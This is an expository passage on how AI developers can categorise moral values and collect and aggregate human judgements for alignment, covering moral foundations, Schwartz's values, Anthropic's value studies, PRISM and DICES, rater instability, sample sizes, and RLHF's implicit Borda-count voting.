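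The scores matched human answers fairly well. They had a correlation of 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 crowdworkers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method also picked up some context, giving "killing time" a score of 0.4. The team then used the score to block bad continuations by GPT-2, another early model. In repeated attempts, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% with no filter to 29% with the strictest one. A single score can therefore be useful for screening.

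The evidence that one dimension is enough for morality is much weaker. The line accounted for only 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, which the team had chosen to include clearly good and clearly bad actions. With randomly chosen verbs, the figure fell to about 15%, and the scores correlated moderately with human answers or not at all. Some individual scores were badly wrong. Eating meat scored −0.6, almost the same as eating humans at −0.7, although the crowdworkers' answers put eating meat at 0.8. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), which applied the method to several languages, describes the single axis as a simplistic model of morality and says the method handles negation poorly and gives a score even to morally neutral sentences.

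Some psychologists defend a single dimension on other grounds. In their theory of dyadic morality, Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein hold that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm, in which one party makes another suffer. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, present this as the main rival to theories with several moral dimensions. Because the harm need only be perceived, the theory can cover acts that seem to hurt nobody. For example, someone who condemns burning a flag in private may think of the soldiers who died for it. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward argued in 2014 that people automatically see victims in such acts.

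If people see a victim whenever they condemn something, though, "harm" applies to every condemned act and can't distinguish one from another. The theory may still be right about how people make moral judgements. But a developer who wants to know why people object to the memoir lie learns little from the label, because losing one's savings and being deceived by one's daughter can both count as harm.

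### Moral foundations

In moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, moral judgement starts from quick intuitions of several kinds. The usual list has five: concerns about suffering (care), cheating (fairness), betrayal of one's group (loyalty), disrespect and disobedience (authority), and degradation (sanctity). *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main argument for separating them. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. Liberals typically stress the individual concerns and conservatives draw more on the group ones, a difference that a list containing only harm would hide.

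The number of moral foundations has changed over time. Haidt later added liberty, and a more recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose three siblings are dividing their mother's estate, and one of them cared for her for years. Equality favours equal shares and proportionality favours a larger share for the sibling who cared for her, but the older list would count both as fairness.

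Yu and colleagues write that studies of people usually find several correlated dimensions. Oliver and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether the standard questionnaire has the structure the theory predicts, or measures the same thing in different groups. The list also has no entry for honesty, so an annotator who reads that the daughter should have told the truth must choose between fairness, because lying resembles cheating, and loyalty, because she betrayed her father's trust.

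Yu and colleagues also looked for the foundations inside language models. They averaged a model's internal activations over about 200 short scenarios for each of the five foundations, then subtracted the average for a contrasting set, such as breaches of social convention, to get a direction for each foundation. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of seven untuned models and five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than comparison posts more often than chance, although the reported lower limit was only 55%, against 50% for guessing. Pushing the activations of 14 models along each direction shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as predicted in 68 of 70 cases.

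Yu and colleagues take these results as support for several moral dimensions over a single dimension of harm. The results show that models can separate the five categories, but not that five is the right number, because the researchers sorted the scenarios into five groups beforehand. They also found finer features within care, some related to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, so models might also be able to separate six categories if care were split in two.

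*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how similar six such directions are in small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.26 for the six foundations and 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The foundations therefore partly overlap, though what they share could be emotional charge rather than morality. The directions did not form the individual and group clusters that the theory predicts, but with only six directions, the test could not have reached conventional statistical significance whatever the data.

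The same paper examined dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller (care against authority). The two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of the direction that marked such a dilemma, and foundations that weren't involved accounted for about 4%. The label "care against authority" therefore describes part of how the model represents the case, but leaves out most of it. Some of the rest may be subject matter, such as hospitals and medicines, rather than further moral considerations.

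Categories on the same list can also differ in reliability. Oliver and colleagues had six chatbots rate 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing in five runs. Consistency between runs, on a measure where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for sanctity but only from 0.05 to 0.57 for loyalty. (The chatbots rated disloyalty as fairly mild, and a narrow spread of ratings can lower this measure.) A single loyalty score therefore deserves less trust than a single sanctity score from the same test.

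### Schwartz's values

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, categorised what people want in life rather than what they condemn. In 1992 he proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who care a lot about power, for instance, tend to care less about universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

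Researchers have found this pattern in hundreds of samples from many cultures and age groups, which is stronger evidence than most lists have. But this evidence supports the order of the values around the circle more than their number. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide more or less finely, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values instead of ten.

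The ten-value version counts both helpfulness and honesty as benevolence, so the daughter's conflict in the memoir between kindness and honesty falls within a single category. The 19-value version divides benevolence into caring for the people close to you and being someone they can depend on. This comes closer to describing her conflict, although someone can be dependable in most ways and still tell a white lie.

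Values such as hedonism and achievement help explain what people pursue, but they are seldom reasons for calling an act right or wrong. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Values in the Wild* that the list also fits chatbots poorly. They argue that a language model's score for "valuing hedonism" is probably a poor guide to how it behaves. Few of the human frameworks they examined included values about reasoning, such as logical coherence, which matter a great deal in an assistant's work.

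### Values named in real conversations

Huang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, built their list from data instead. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required subjective judgement. A Claude model read each conversation and used one to four words to name each value that the reply expressed. This produced 3,307 different names. The team then grouped names with similar meanings into 266 clusters, those clusters into 26 broader ones, and those into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

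A list this long keeps distinctions that shorter lists lose, such as those between patient autonomy, learner autonomy and team autonomy, which raise different problems. Rare entries can also be useful. "Sexual exploitation" and "dominance" led the team to conversations in which users may have bypassed the model's safety training.

The total of 3,307 is not an estimate of how many moral values there are, because Huang and colleagues count any consideration about how to respond well as a value. Their list includes thoroughness and technical excellence, and practical and epistemic values make up more than half of all occurrences. The total also depends on the sample size and on a privacy rule that removed names found in only a few conversations. A larger sample would probably have produced a longer list.

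Three quarters of the value names occurred less than 0.04% of the time, while "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations. Reviewers checked the model's labels for 80 conversations and accepted them 98.8% of the time. The team asked them to think of the values they would have named and check that the labels covered these well, which is easier to satisfy than an exact match. The review did not test whether two people working separately would choose the same names.

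### From 3,307 values to four axes

A list of thousands of values is too long for comparing models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* described a five-step procedure for shortening it.

1. Researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 with distinct enough meanings.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages, or roughly 5,000 for each combination.
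3. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.
4. The researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user had expressed.
5. They looked for values that tended to occur together and combined these into four axes.

| Axis | Typical values at one end | Typical values at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
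| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour–execution | Honesty, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation |

The four axes capture 15% of the variation, and The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies that this means the variation left after the adjustments in step 4. After step 3, each conversation is a row of 339 ones and zeros. The adjustments turn each entry into a difference *r* from what the task, topic and user's values would predict. Suppose someone tries to reconstruct all 339 differences from the conversation's four axis positions, and call each reconstructed value *r̂*. Under the usual definition, the share of variation captured, with the sums taken over every value in every conversation, is

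1 − Σ(*r* − *r̂*)² / Σ*r*².

A perfect reconstruction would give 100%, and one no better than guessing zero every time would give 0%. A figure of 15% means that knowing the four positions reduces the squared error by 15%, not that the axes cover 15% of the values or of morality. By comparison, if all 339 labels varied equally and independently, four axes could capture only about 1.2% of the variation (4/339).

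Much of the other 85% may have nothing to do with morality. Some of it is probably random labelling error, which no set of axes could capture. Suppose a value is really present in 10% of conversations and the labelling model gets 5% of its decisions wrong at random (both numbers are invented). The model will mark the value as present in 14% of conversations. The variance of a present-or-absent label is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the label appears, so the variance here is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. The errors contribute 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 of this, or 39%. If the value is really present in only 1% of conversations, errors account for 86%.

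Another part comes from values that matter mostly in particular subjects, such as patient autonomy in medical conversations. Adjusting for topic removes the average difference between medical and other conversations, but medical replies still differ in whether they express the value. This variation can be morally important, yet it adds almost nothing to an axis that describes conversations of every kind. Because the method finds what often varies together, a value that decides a few very serious cases may barely affect the result.

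The axes that do emerge are largely about style. Two replies might both tell the daughter that her lie was kind, one in a sentence and the other after four paragraphs on trust and family. They would be far apart on depth–brevity despite giving the same moral verdict. Warmth–rigour describes how Claude treats the user, although its range from encouragement to accuracy resembles the daughter's own dilemma. A reply could be very warm and still urge her to tell her father the truth. The deference–caution axis has more moral content, because harm reduction is at one end.

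A reply in the middle of an axis may express the values at both ends or at neither. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigour, and more deference with less caution. On each of the other two axes, values from both ends could appear in the same conversation.

Anthropic found consistent but small differences between its models. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth, deference and brevity, Opus 4.6 towards rigour, deference and brevity, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. The widest gap Anthropic reports on the deference–caution scale is between Opus 4.7, at 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6, at 0.14 towards deference. If positions follow a bell curve with a similar spread for each model, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models.

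Claude's replies also varied by language, with the warmest in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigorous in English and Russian. Arabic replies showed the most deference and English ones the most caution, while Dutch replies tended towards candour and Indonesian ones towards execution. Anthropic points out that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. It doesn't yet know why the differences arise or how many of them are desirable.

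Anthropic takes the match between these profiles and people's impressions of the models as a sign that its method measures something real. That is reasonable, but the check is not independent. The Decoder notes that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, did the labelling, and that the profiles match descriptions Anthropic had already given. Anthropic reviewed some labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining language bias.

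### Value conflicts that written principles leave open

Researchers can also use a long list of values to test a short list of principles. Several AI companies train their models on a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request, about whether an internet company should charge poorer rural communities less than wealthy cities, sets social equity against business effectiveness.

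The team sent more than 300,000 requests, each involving two values, to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A Claude model scored each reply on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the team's threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

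The companies have different documents and the team designed the requests to be difficult, so these totals alone don't show that the documents are too coarse. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because all five had the same specification. Three models from different companies judged whether the replies complied with it. All five replies broke the specification in 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If all five replies break the rules despite taking different approaches, the rules may well conflict. For example, OpenAI's models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous information, and some requests made it hard to do both.

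In other cases the specification drew too few distinctions. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused, but the judges passed every reply. This may be enough for a company that only wants the specification to set limits, but the specification needs more detail if it is also meant to teach a model which acceptable answer is better.

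The three judges often disagreed with each other too. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judged a home-school science curriculum without evolution acceptable because nothing in it was false, and another judged it inaccurate because of the omission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that the values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that differences in training data may explain some of the divergence.

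More principles would not necessarily remove the conflicts. Dividing "avoid harm" into ten kinds of harm doesn't settle when a user's good intentions should outweigh the harm. To settle that, a document needs priorities, worked examples or some guidance on how to judge.

### What a longer list costs

Longer lists of moral categories distinguish cases that shorter lists treat as the same, but the number of possible conflicts between categories grows much faster than the list, because *n* categories form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

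| List | Categories | Pairs | Kindness and honesty in the memoir case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral direction in BERT | 1 | 0 | Combined in one score |
| Moral foundations, original list | 5 | 10 | Care against fairness or loyalty |
| Schwartz's first list | 10 | 45 | Both under benevolence |
| Schwartz's later list | 19 | 171 | Caring against dependability |
| Anthropic's grouped list | 339 | 57,291 | Separate labels, with several for honesty |
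| *Values in the Wild* | 3,307 | 5,466,471 | Separate labels, with many near-synonyms |

A longer list of categories isn't always better for a particular case, because it may still combine concerns that need to be distinguished there. Schwartz's ten values combine the daughter's two concerns, while the five foundations separate them, though awkwardly.

Near-synonyms are a problem for lists that start from a model's free-text labels, such as the lists in ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*. Even after Anthropic's researchers grouped similar values by hand, "honesty", "intellectual honesty" and "transparency" remained separate. If one annotator chooses "honesty" and another "transparency" for the same sentence, the data will record a difference in wording as a disagreement about values.

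Rare labels also make it hard to compare groups. A value that occurs in 0.04% of conversations would appear about twice in the 5,000 Anthropic had for each model and language. If it appeared four times in Hindi and once in Dutch, the difference could easily be chance.

Labelling can be unreliable even with a short list of categories. Oliver and colleagues used two simple word-counting methods to sort the chatbots' one-sentence justifications into six foundations, and each method picked the intended foundation only about 56% of the time. Some of the errors presumably came from the methods rather than the categories, since counting words doesn't account for negation or idioms.

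### Checks for choosing a level

Before settling on a list, a developer can have two or more people label the same rationales without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree is misleading for rare labels. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 rationales, each marks "filial piety" in 10 of them, and they have only two of these in common. They agree on 984 of the 1,000, or 98.4%, mostly because both left the label off. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement expected by chance *p<sub>e</sub>*:

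κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

Chance agreement here is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so kappa is only about 0.19. The label needs a clearer definition or should be merged with another.

Agreement alone would always favour short lists, since annotators who have only one category can't disagree. The developer therefore also needs to know what a list loses, and one way to find out is to test how well it predicts new judgements. Researchers could fit one model with the five foundations, another with Schwartz's 19 values and a third with the 339 values, using 80% of a set of human judgements, and compare their errors on the remaining 20%. The models need to be tested on judgements they weren't fitted to because one with more categories can fit the original data better just by memorising chance patterns. If the longer list doesn't reduce the error on new judgements,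 its extra distinctions aren't helping with that task.

Predicting individual people's judgements is better than predicting only the overall split. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) points out that a model of the overall distribution doesn't show which raters disagree or why. A list of moral categories could predict that 30% of people will call the memoir lie wrong without identifying any of them. A harder test is whether the values someone cited in earlier cases predict their verdict on a new one.

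The two checks can also show which categories to merge. If merging "honesty" and "transparency" raises agreement between annotators and leaves the prediction error unchanged, little is lost by merging them. If merging "honesty" and "kindness" raises agreement but increases the prediction error, the distinction is worth keeping, and the annotators may need better instructions.

Researchers can also test categories by changing the facts of a case. Suppose annotators have sorted the 30 people who call the lie wrong into those who fear for the father's savings and those who think he is owed the truth. A researcher could tell all 30 that the father has decided not to pay for a print run. If most of the first group change their verdict and most of the second don't, the two labels mark a real difference. If both groups change their verdicts at the same rate, the labels may only reflect how people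 phrased their objections.

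## Collecting and combining people's judgements

Testing a list of moral categories requires human judgements. To collect and use them, a developer has to decide whom to ask, what answers to allow, whether to keep each person's answer, and how to combine the answers. Each decision can erase differences between people's judgements that later steps can't restore.

### Whom to ask

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of people matters. They had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They asked for some conversations about the participant's own values and some about controversial subjects, so many of the 8,011 conversations are about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

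The models' ranking changed depending on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

The team then simulated a few people choosing one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans, found each group's favourite model, and checked how the rest of the US sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that other people liked less, and groups of men tended to choose worse for everyone else. Groups of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole, but they chose worse than representative groups did for non-white participants. No model satisfied a majority, and even the most popular one was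 people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw up to four replies.

The PRISM dataset includes people from 75 countries but does not represent those countries' populations. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Only the British and American samples, with 300 people each, were matched to census figures, and only for age, gender and ethnicity.

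### What people can answer

PRISM participants rated replies by moving a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues preferred this to asking which reply was better because ratings can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. Ratings also show how strongly someone prefers a reply. But they are more tiring to give and harder to compare between people, because one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

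The options people are given matter as much as the scale. If a survey about the memoir allows only "acceptable" and "wrong", the 15% who think it depends on the father's plans must pick one of those. In preference datasets, language models usually write the options, and they tend to write similar ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference.

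To see how common the problem is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had picked to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and the range of the models' English replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express more varied values.

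A simple change to the prompt worked much better. When the team asked one model for four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these more varied sets also learned to express a chosen value. They beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons, compared with roughly half for models fine-tuned on similar replies. A language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a preference from varied options, but not that they would satisfy real people who hold those values.

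### Keeping each person's answer

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, and many store only the majority's label. Suppose 40% of a population would call a chatbot's reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would still call it unsafe 35% of the time, and a majority of five would do so 32% of the time. The stored label doesn't show that people disagreed about the reply, or that the panel's majority differed from the population's.

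In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item and kept them all. The items were conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, covers many more prompts than DICES and, unlike PRISM, includes some prompts that several people judged.

| Dataset | Participants | Material | People judging each item |
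|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | Usually one |
| DICES-990 | 173 in India and the United States | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
| DICES-350 | 123 in the United States | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |

PRISM is suited to studies of how one person's preferences vary across topics, and DICES to studies of how people disagree about the same conversation. Keeping individual answers also lets other researchers use the data for new purposes. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies fine-tuning models for individual users, relies on PRISM because few other datasets link people's preferences to detailed profiles. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices, so researchers can check whether people who chose the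 same reply had the same reason.

In DICES-350, the crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label for 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The crowd was not necessarily wrong. The experts help write the rules for safety ratings, so they know better what the rules prohibit, but the crowd's labels may be better evidence of what users find harmful.

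Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as "diversity" rather than "bias", because a system may need to account for them to work well for different people. They cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from other raters. These groups are often targets of insults, so a majority vote may discard the best-informed answers.

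### Careless and unstable answers

Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness. The DICES team removed 19 of the 123 raters from the smaller dataset for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The researchers acknowledge that they still can't fully separate sincere disagreement from noise.

Attentive people are also inconsistent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. For three of these pairs, almost everyone favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. That fell to 86–88% for the other three pairs, which were controversial.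 Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give different answers in two randomly chosen sessions about 24% of the time.

Later work found similar rates. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants three times, about a week apart, about dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of those participants changed their answer about whether someone should make the sacrifice.

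Instability on this scale can't explain the most even splits. In one of the controversial kidney pairs, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, and people kept to their usual choice 86% of the time. If everyone had the same usual choice, the split would have been about 86 to 14, so most of the disagreement must have been between people. But a single survey that found a split of 86 to 14 couldn't show whether 14% of people hold a minority view or everyone occasionally changes their answer.

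A change of mind can come from reflection rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues found that people's judgements were less stable when they found a case difficult or considered more features of the patients. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. When asked for their reasons in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A developer would presumably want to keep changes that came from reflection and ignore those that came from fatigue, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

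Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each participant's choices, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A developer can estimate the problem by asking some participants the same questions again and asking anyone who changes their answer why. The repeat answers also show how closely any model could be expected to match these people.

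### How many people each group needs

Even with careful and consistent participants, small groups give imprecise results. If a share *p* of a group holds a view, the standard error of an estimate from *n* randomly chosen members is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When judgements are split about evenly, the standard error for a sample of 32 is √(0.25/32) = 0.088, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, so if half of the 32 call the daughter's lie acceptable, the true share could easily be anywhere from 33% to 67%. A margin of ±5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² people, or about 385, and the difference between two groups of that size still has a margin of ±7 points. Fewer people are needed when most of them agree. With a 90 to 10 split, about 139 are enough for a margin of ±5 points.

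These numbers grow quickly when a developer combines characteristics. Five age bands, two genders and six religions make 60 groups, which at 385 people each would require about 23,000 participants. If PRISM's 1,500 participants were spread evenly over the 60 groups, each would have 25 people and a standard error of 10 points. DICES-350 used only 12 groups, based on age and ethnicity, but had about eight raters per group after the quality checks, which gives a standard error of about 18 points for any one conversation. Some groups are also hard to find. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample would need about 385,000 people to include 385 of its members.

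Partial pooling can reduce the cost. It moves each group's result towards the overall result, and moves it further if the group is small:

estimate = *w* × group result + (1 − *w*) × overall result, where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's result and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups. Suppose 55% of all participants accept the daughter's lie, but 70% of a group of 32 do. If groups typically differ by about 10 points (*τ* = 0.10), then *w* is 0.56 and the group's estimate is 63%. If the group had 385 members, *w* would be 0.94 and the estimate would be 69%.

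Partial pooling assumes that the other groups are a reasonable guide to this one. If the group is unusual, partial pooling makes it look more like the majority than it is, and small minorities with distinctive views are the most likely to be misrepresented. More elaborate versions predict a group's view from the separate effects of age, gender and religion. These work well if the effects mostly add together, but they may miss a view that is common only among, say, young women of one religion. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating such assumptions, reporting how many people are in each group, and testing the method on combinations of characteristics that weren't in the data used to fit it. Partial pooling also can't correct for unrepresentative recruitment. If the crowdworkers in a religious group are less devout than its other members, the estimate will be wrong however many crowdworkers take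 part.

### Majority, mean, Borda and worst-group rules

Suppose an assistant can give the daughter a blunt reply, A, or a cautious one, B. Sixty percent of raters give A +1 and 40% give it −3, while all of them give B 0.

A majority vote picks A, because 60% prefer it. The mean picks B, because A's average rating is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, which is below B's. A worst-group rule picks the option with the highest rating from the group that likes it least. If the 60% and the 40% are the two groups, this rule also picks B, because the lowest group rating is 0 for B and −3 for A.

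The Borda count ranks options by the average share of pairwise comparisons they win. With only two options it agrees with the majority, so if 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, A wins. Adding a third reply, C, can change the result. C is the same as B except for a spelling mistake, and everyone rates it slightly lower than B. A beats both of the others by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of comparisons against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

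| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice once C is added |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | A |
| Mean rating | B | B |
| Borda count | A | B |
| Worst group | B | B |

A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. The mean reflects this, but it assumes that a point means the same from everyone and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. If the 60% had expressed the same mild liking as +3, A's mean would have been +0.6 and A would have won. The worst-group rule protects minorities of any size, so 1% of people rating A at −3 would block it even if everyone else rated it +1. This is sensible if −3 stands for serious harm but not if it stands for annoyance.

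The result can also depend on how someone divides people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if a developer gives every group equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes.

### Training as a hidden vote

Developers who train a model on human preferences also use an aggregation rule, often without deliberately choosing one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. This function scores each reply without information about who made the choices.

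Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting scores rank the options by Borda count. The reason is fairly simple if people compare every pair of options equally often and there is plenty of data. Let *s<sub>a</sub>* be the score of option *a*, *p*(*a*, *b*) the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and σ the function that turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices as well as it can, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

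Σ<sub>*b*</sub> σ(*s<sub>a</sub>* − *s<sub>b</sub>*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*).

The sums run over all the options, counting an option against itself as half a win. The left side increases with *s<sub>a</sub>*, so an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score. In the example, a reward function trained on A and B would favour A, but one trained on all three replies would favour B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box" and lists sensitivity to near-copies like C among the problems that RLHF inherits from voting.

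Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students, but a few need the information to afford college. Training on pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good on average.

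The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, because the comparisons don't always contain the necessary information. The two rankings agree under some conditions, for instance if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. But moral questions often break that condition, because they have one option that most people mildly like and a few find intolerable.

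People can also gain influence under Borda by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen participant decides. Honesty is then the best strategy, but almost all the other participants may dislike the outcome.

### Worst-off groups and distortion

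Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how well a single reward function predicts a minority's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' relative size. When the groups were the same size, the reward function predicted the first group's choices with 70% accuracy and the second group's with 67%. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second.

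Their alternative sorts users into clusters by their choices and learns a reward function for each cluster. It then repeatedly trains the model to do better for whichever cluster is currently worst off. The resulting model won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained with a single reward function on the ten-to-one data won 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller.

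Protecting the minority therefore did not make the results worse for the majority here, but this is weak evidence about real people because the annotators were simulated and GPT-4 was the judge. Some preferences are also easier to reconcile than others. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a single review could satisfy both. That isn't possible when one group wants a reply to excuse the daughter's lie and the other wants it to condemn the lie.

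Real groups also overlap, since the same person may be young, religious and a parent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that learning separately for every combination of *K* overlapping groups can require up to 2<sup>*K*</sup> learning problems. Ten groups could require 1,024 problems, each with a small part of the data.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether RLHF serves people well on average. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, people could get as little as half the average benefit that was possible. They measure benefit from 0 to 1 and assume that someone prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where *u* is the benefit to that person and *β* is how reliably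 people choose what benefits them more.

Under this assumption, it is hard to tell from people's choices how strong their strong preferences are. If *β* is 5, someone who would gain 0.5 from *x* chooses it 92% of the time, and someone who would gain twice as much chooses it 99% of the time. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2. When *β* is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible benefit. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about *β*, and can be far higher when developers also keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do.

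Inconsistent choices help here. If the example is rescaled so that −3 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 1, B is at 0.75. With *β* at 5, the 60% who mildly prefer A would choose it only 78% of the time, and the 40% who strongly dislike it would choose it 2% of the time. A would then win about 48% of comparisons, so the majority vote would switch to B. Some of the wavering in the kidney studies may also reflect weak preferences. If so, a developer who removed it would lose information.

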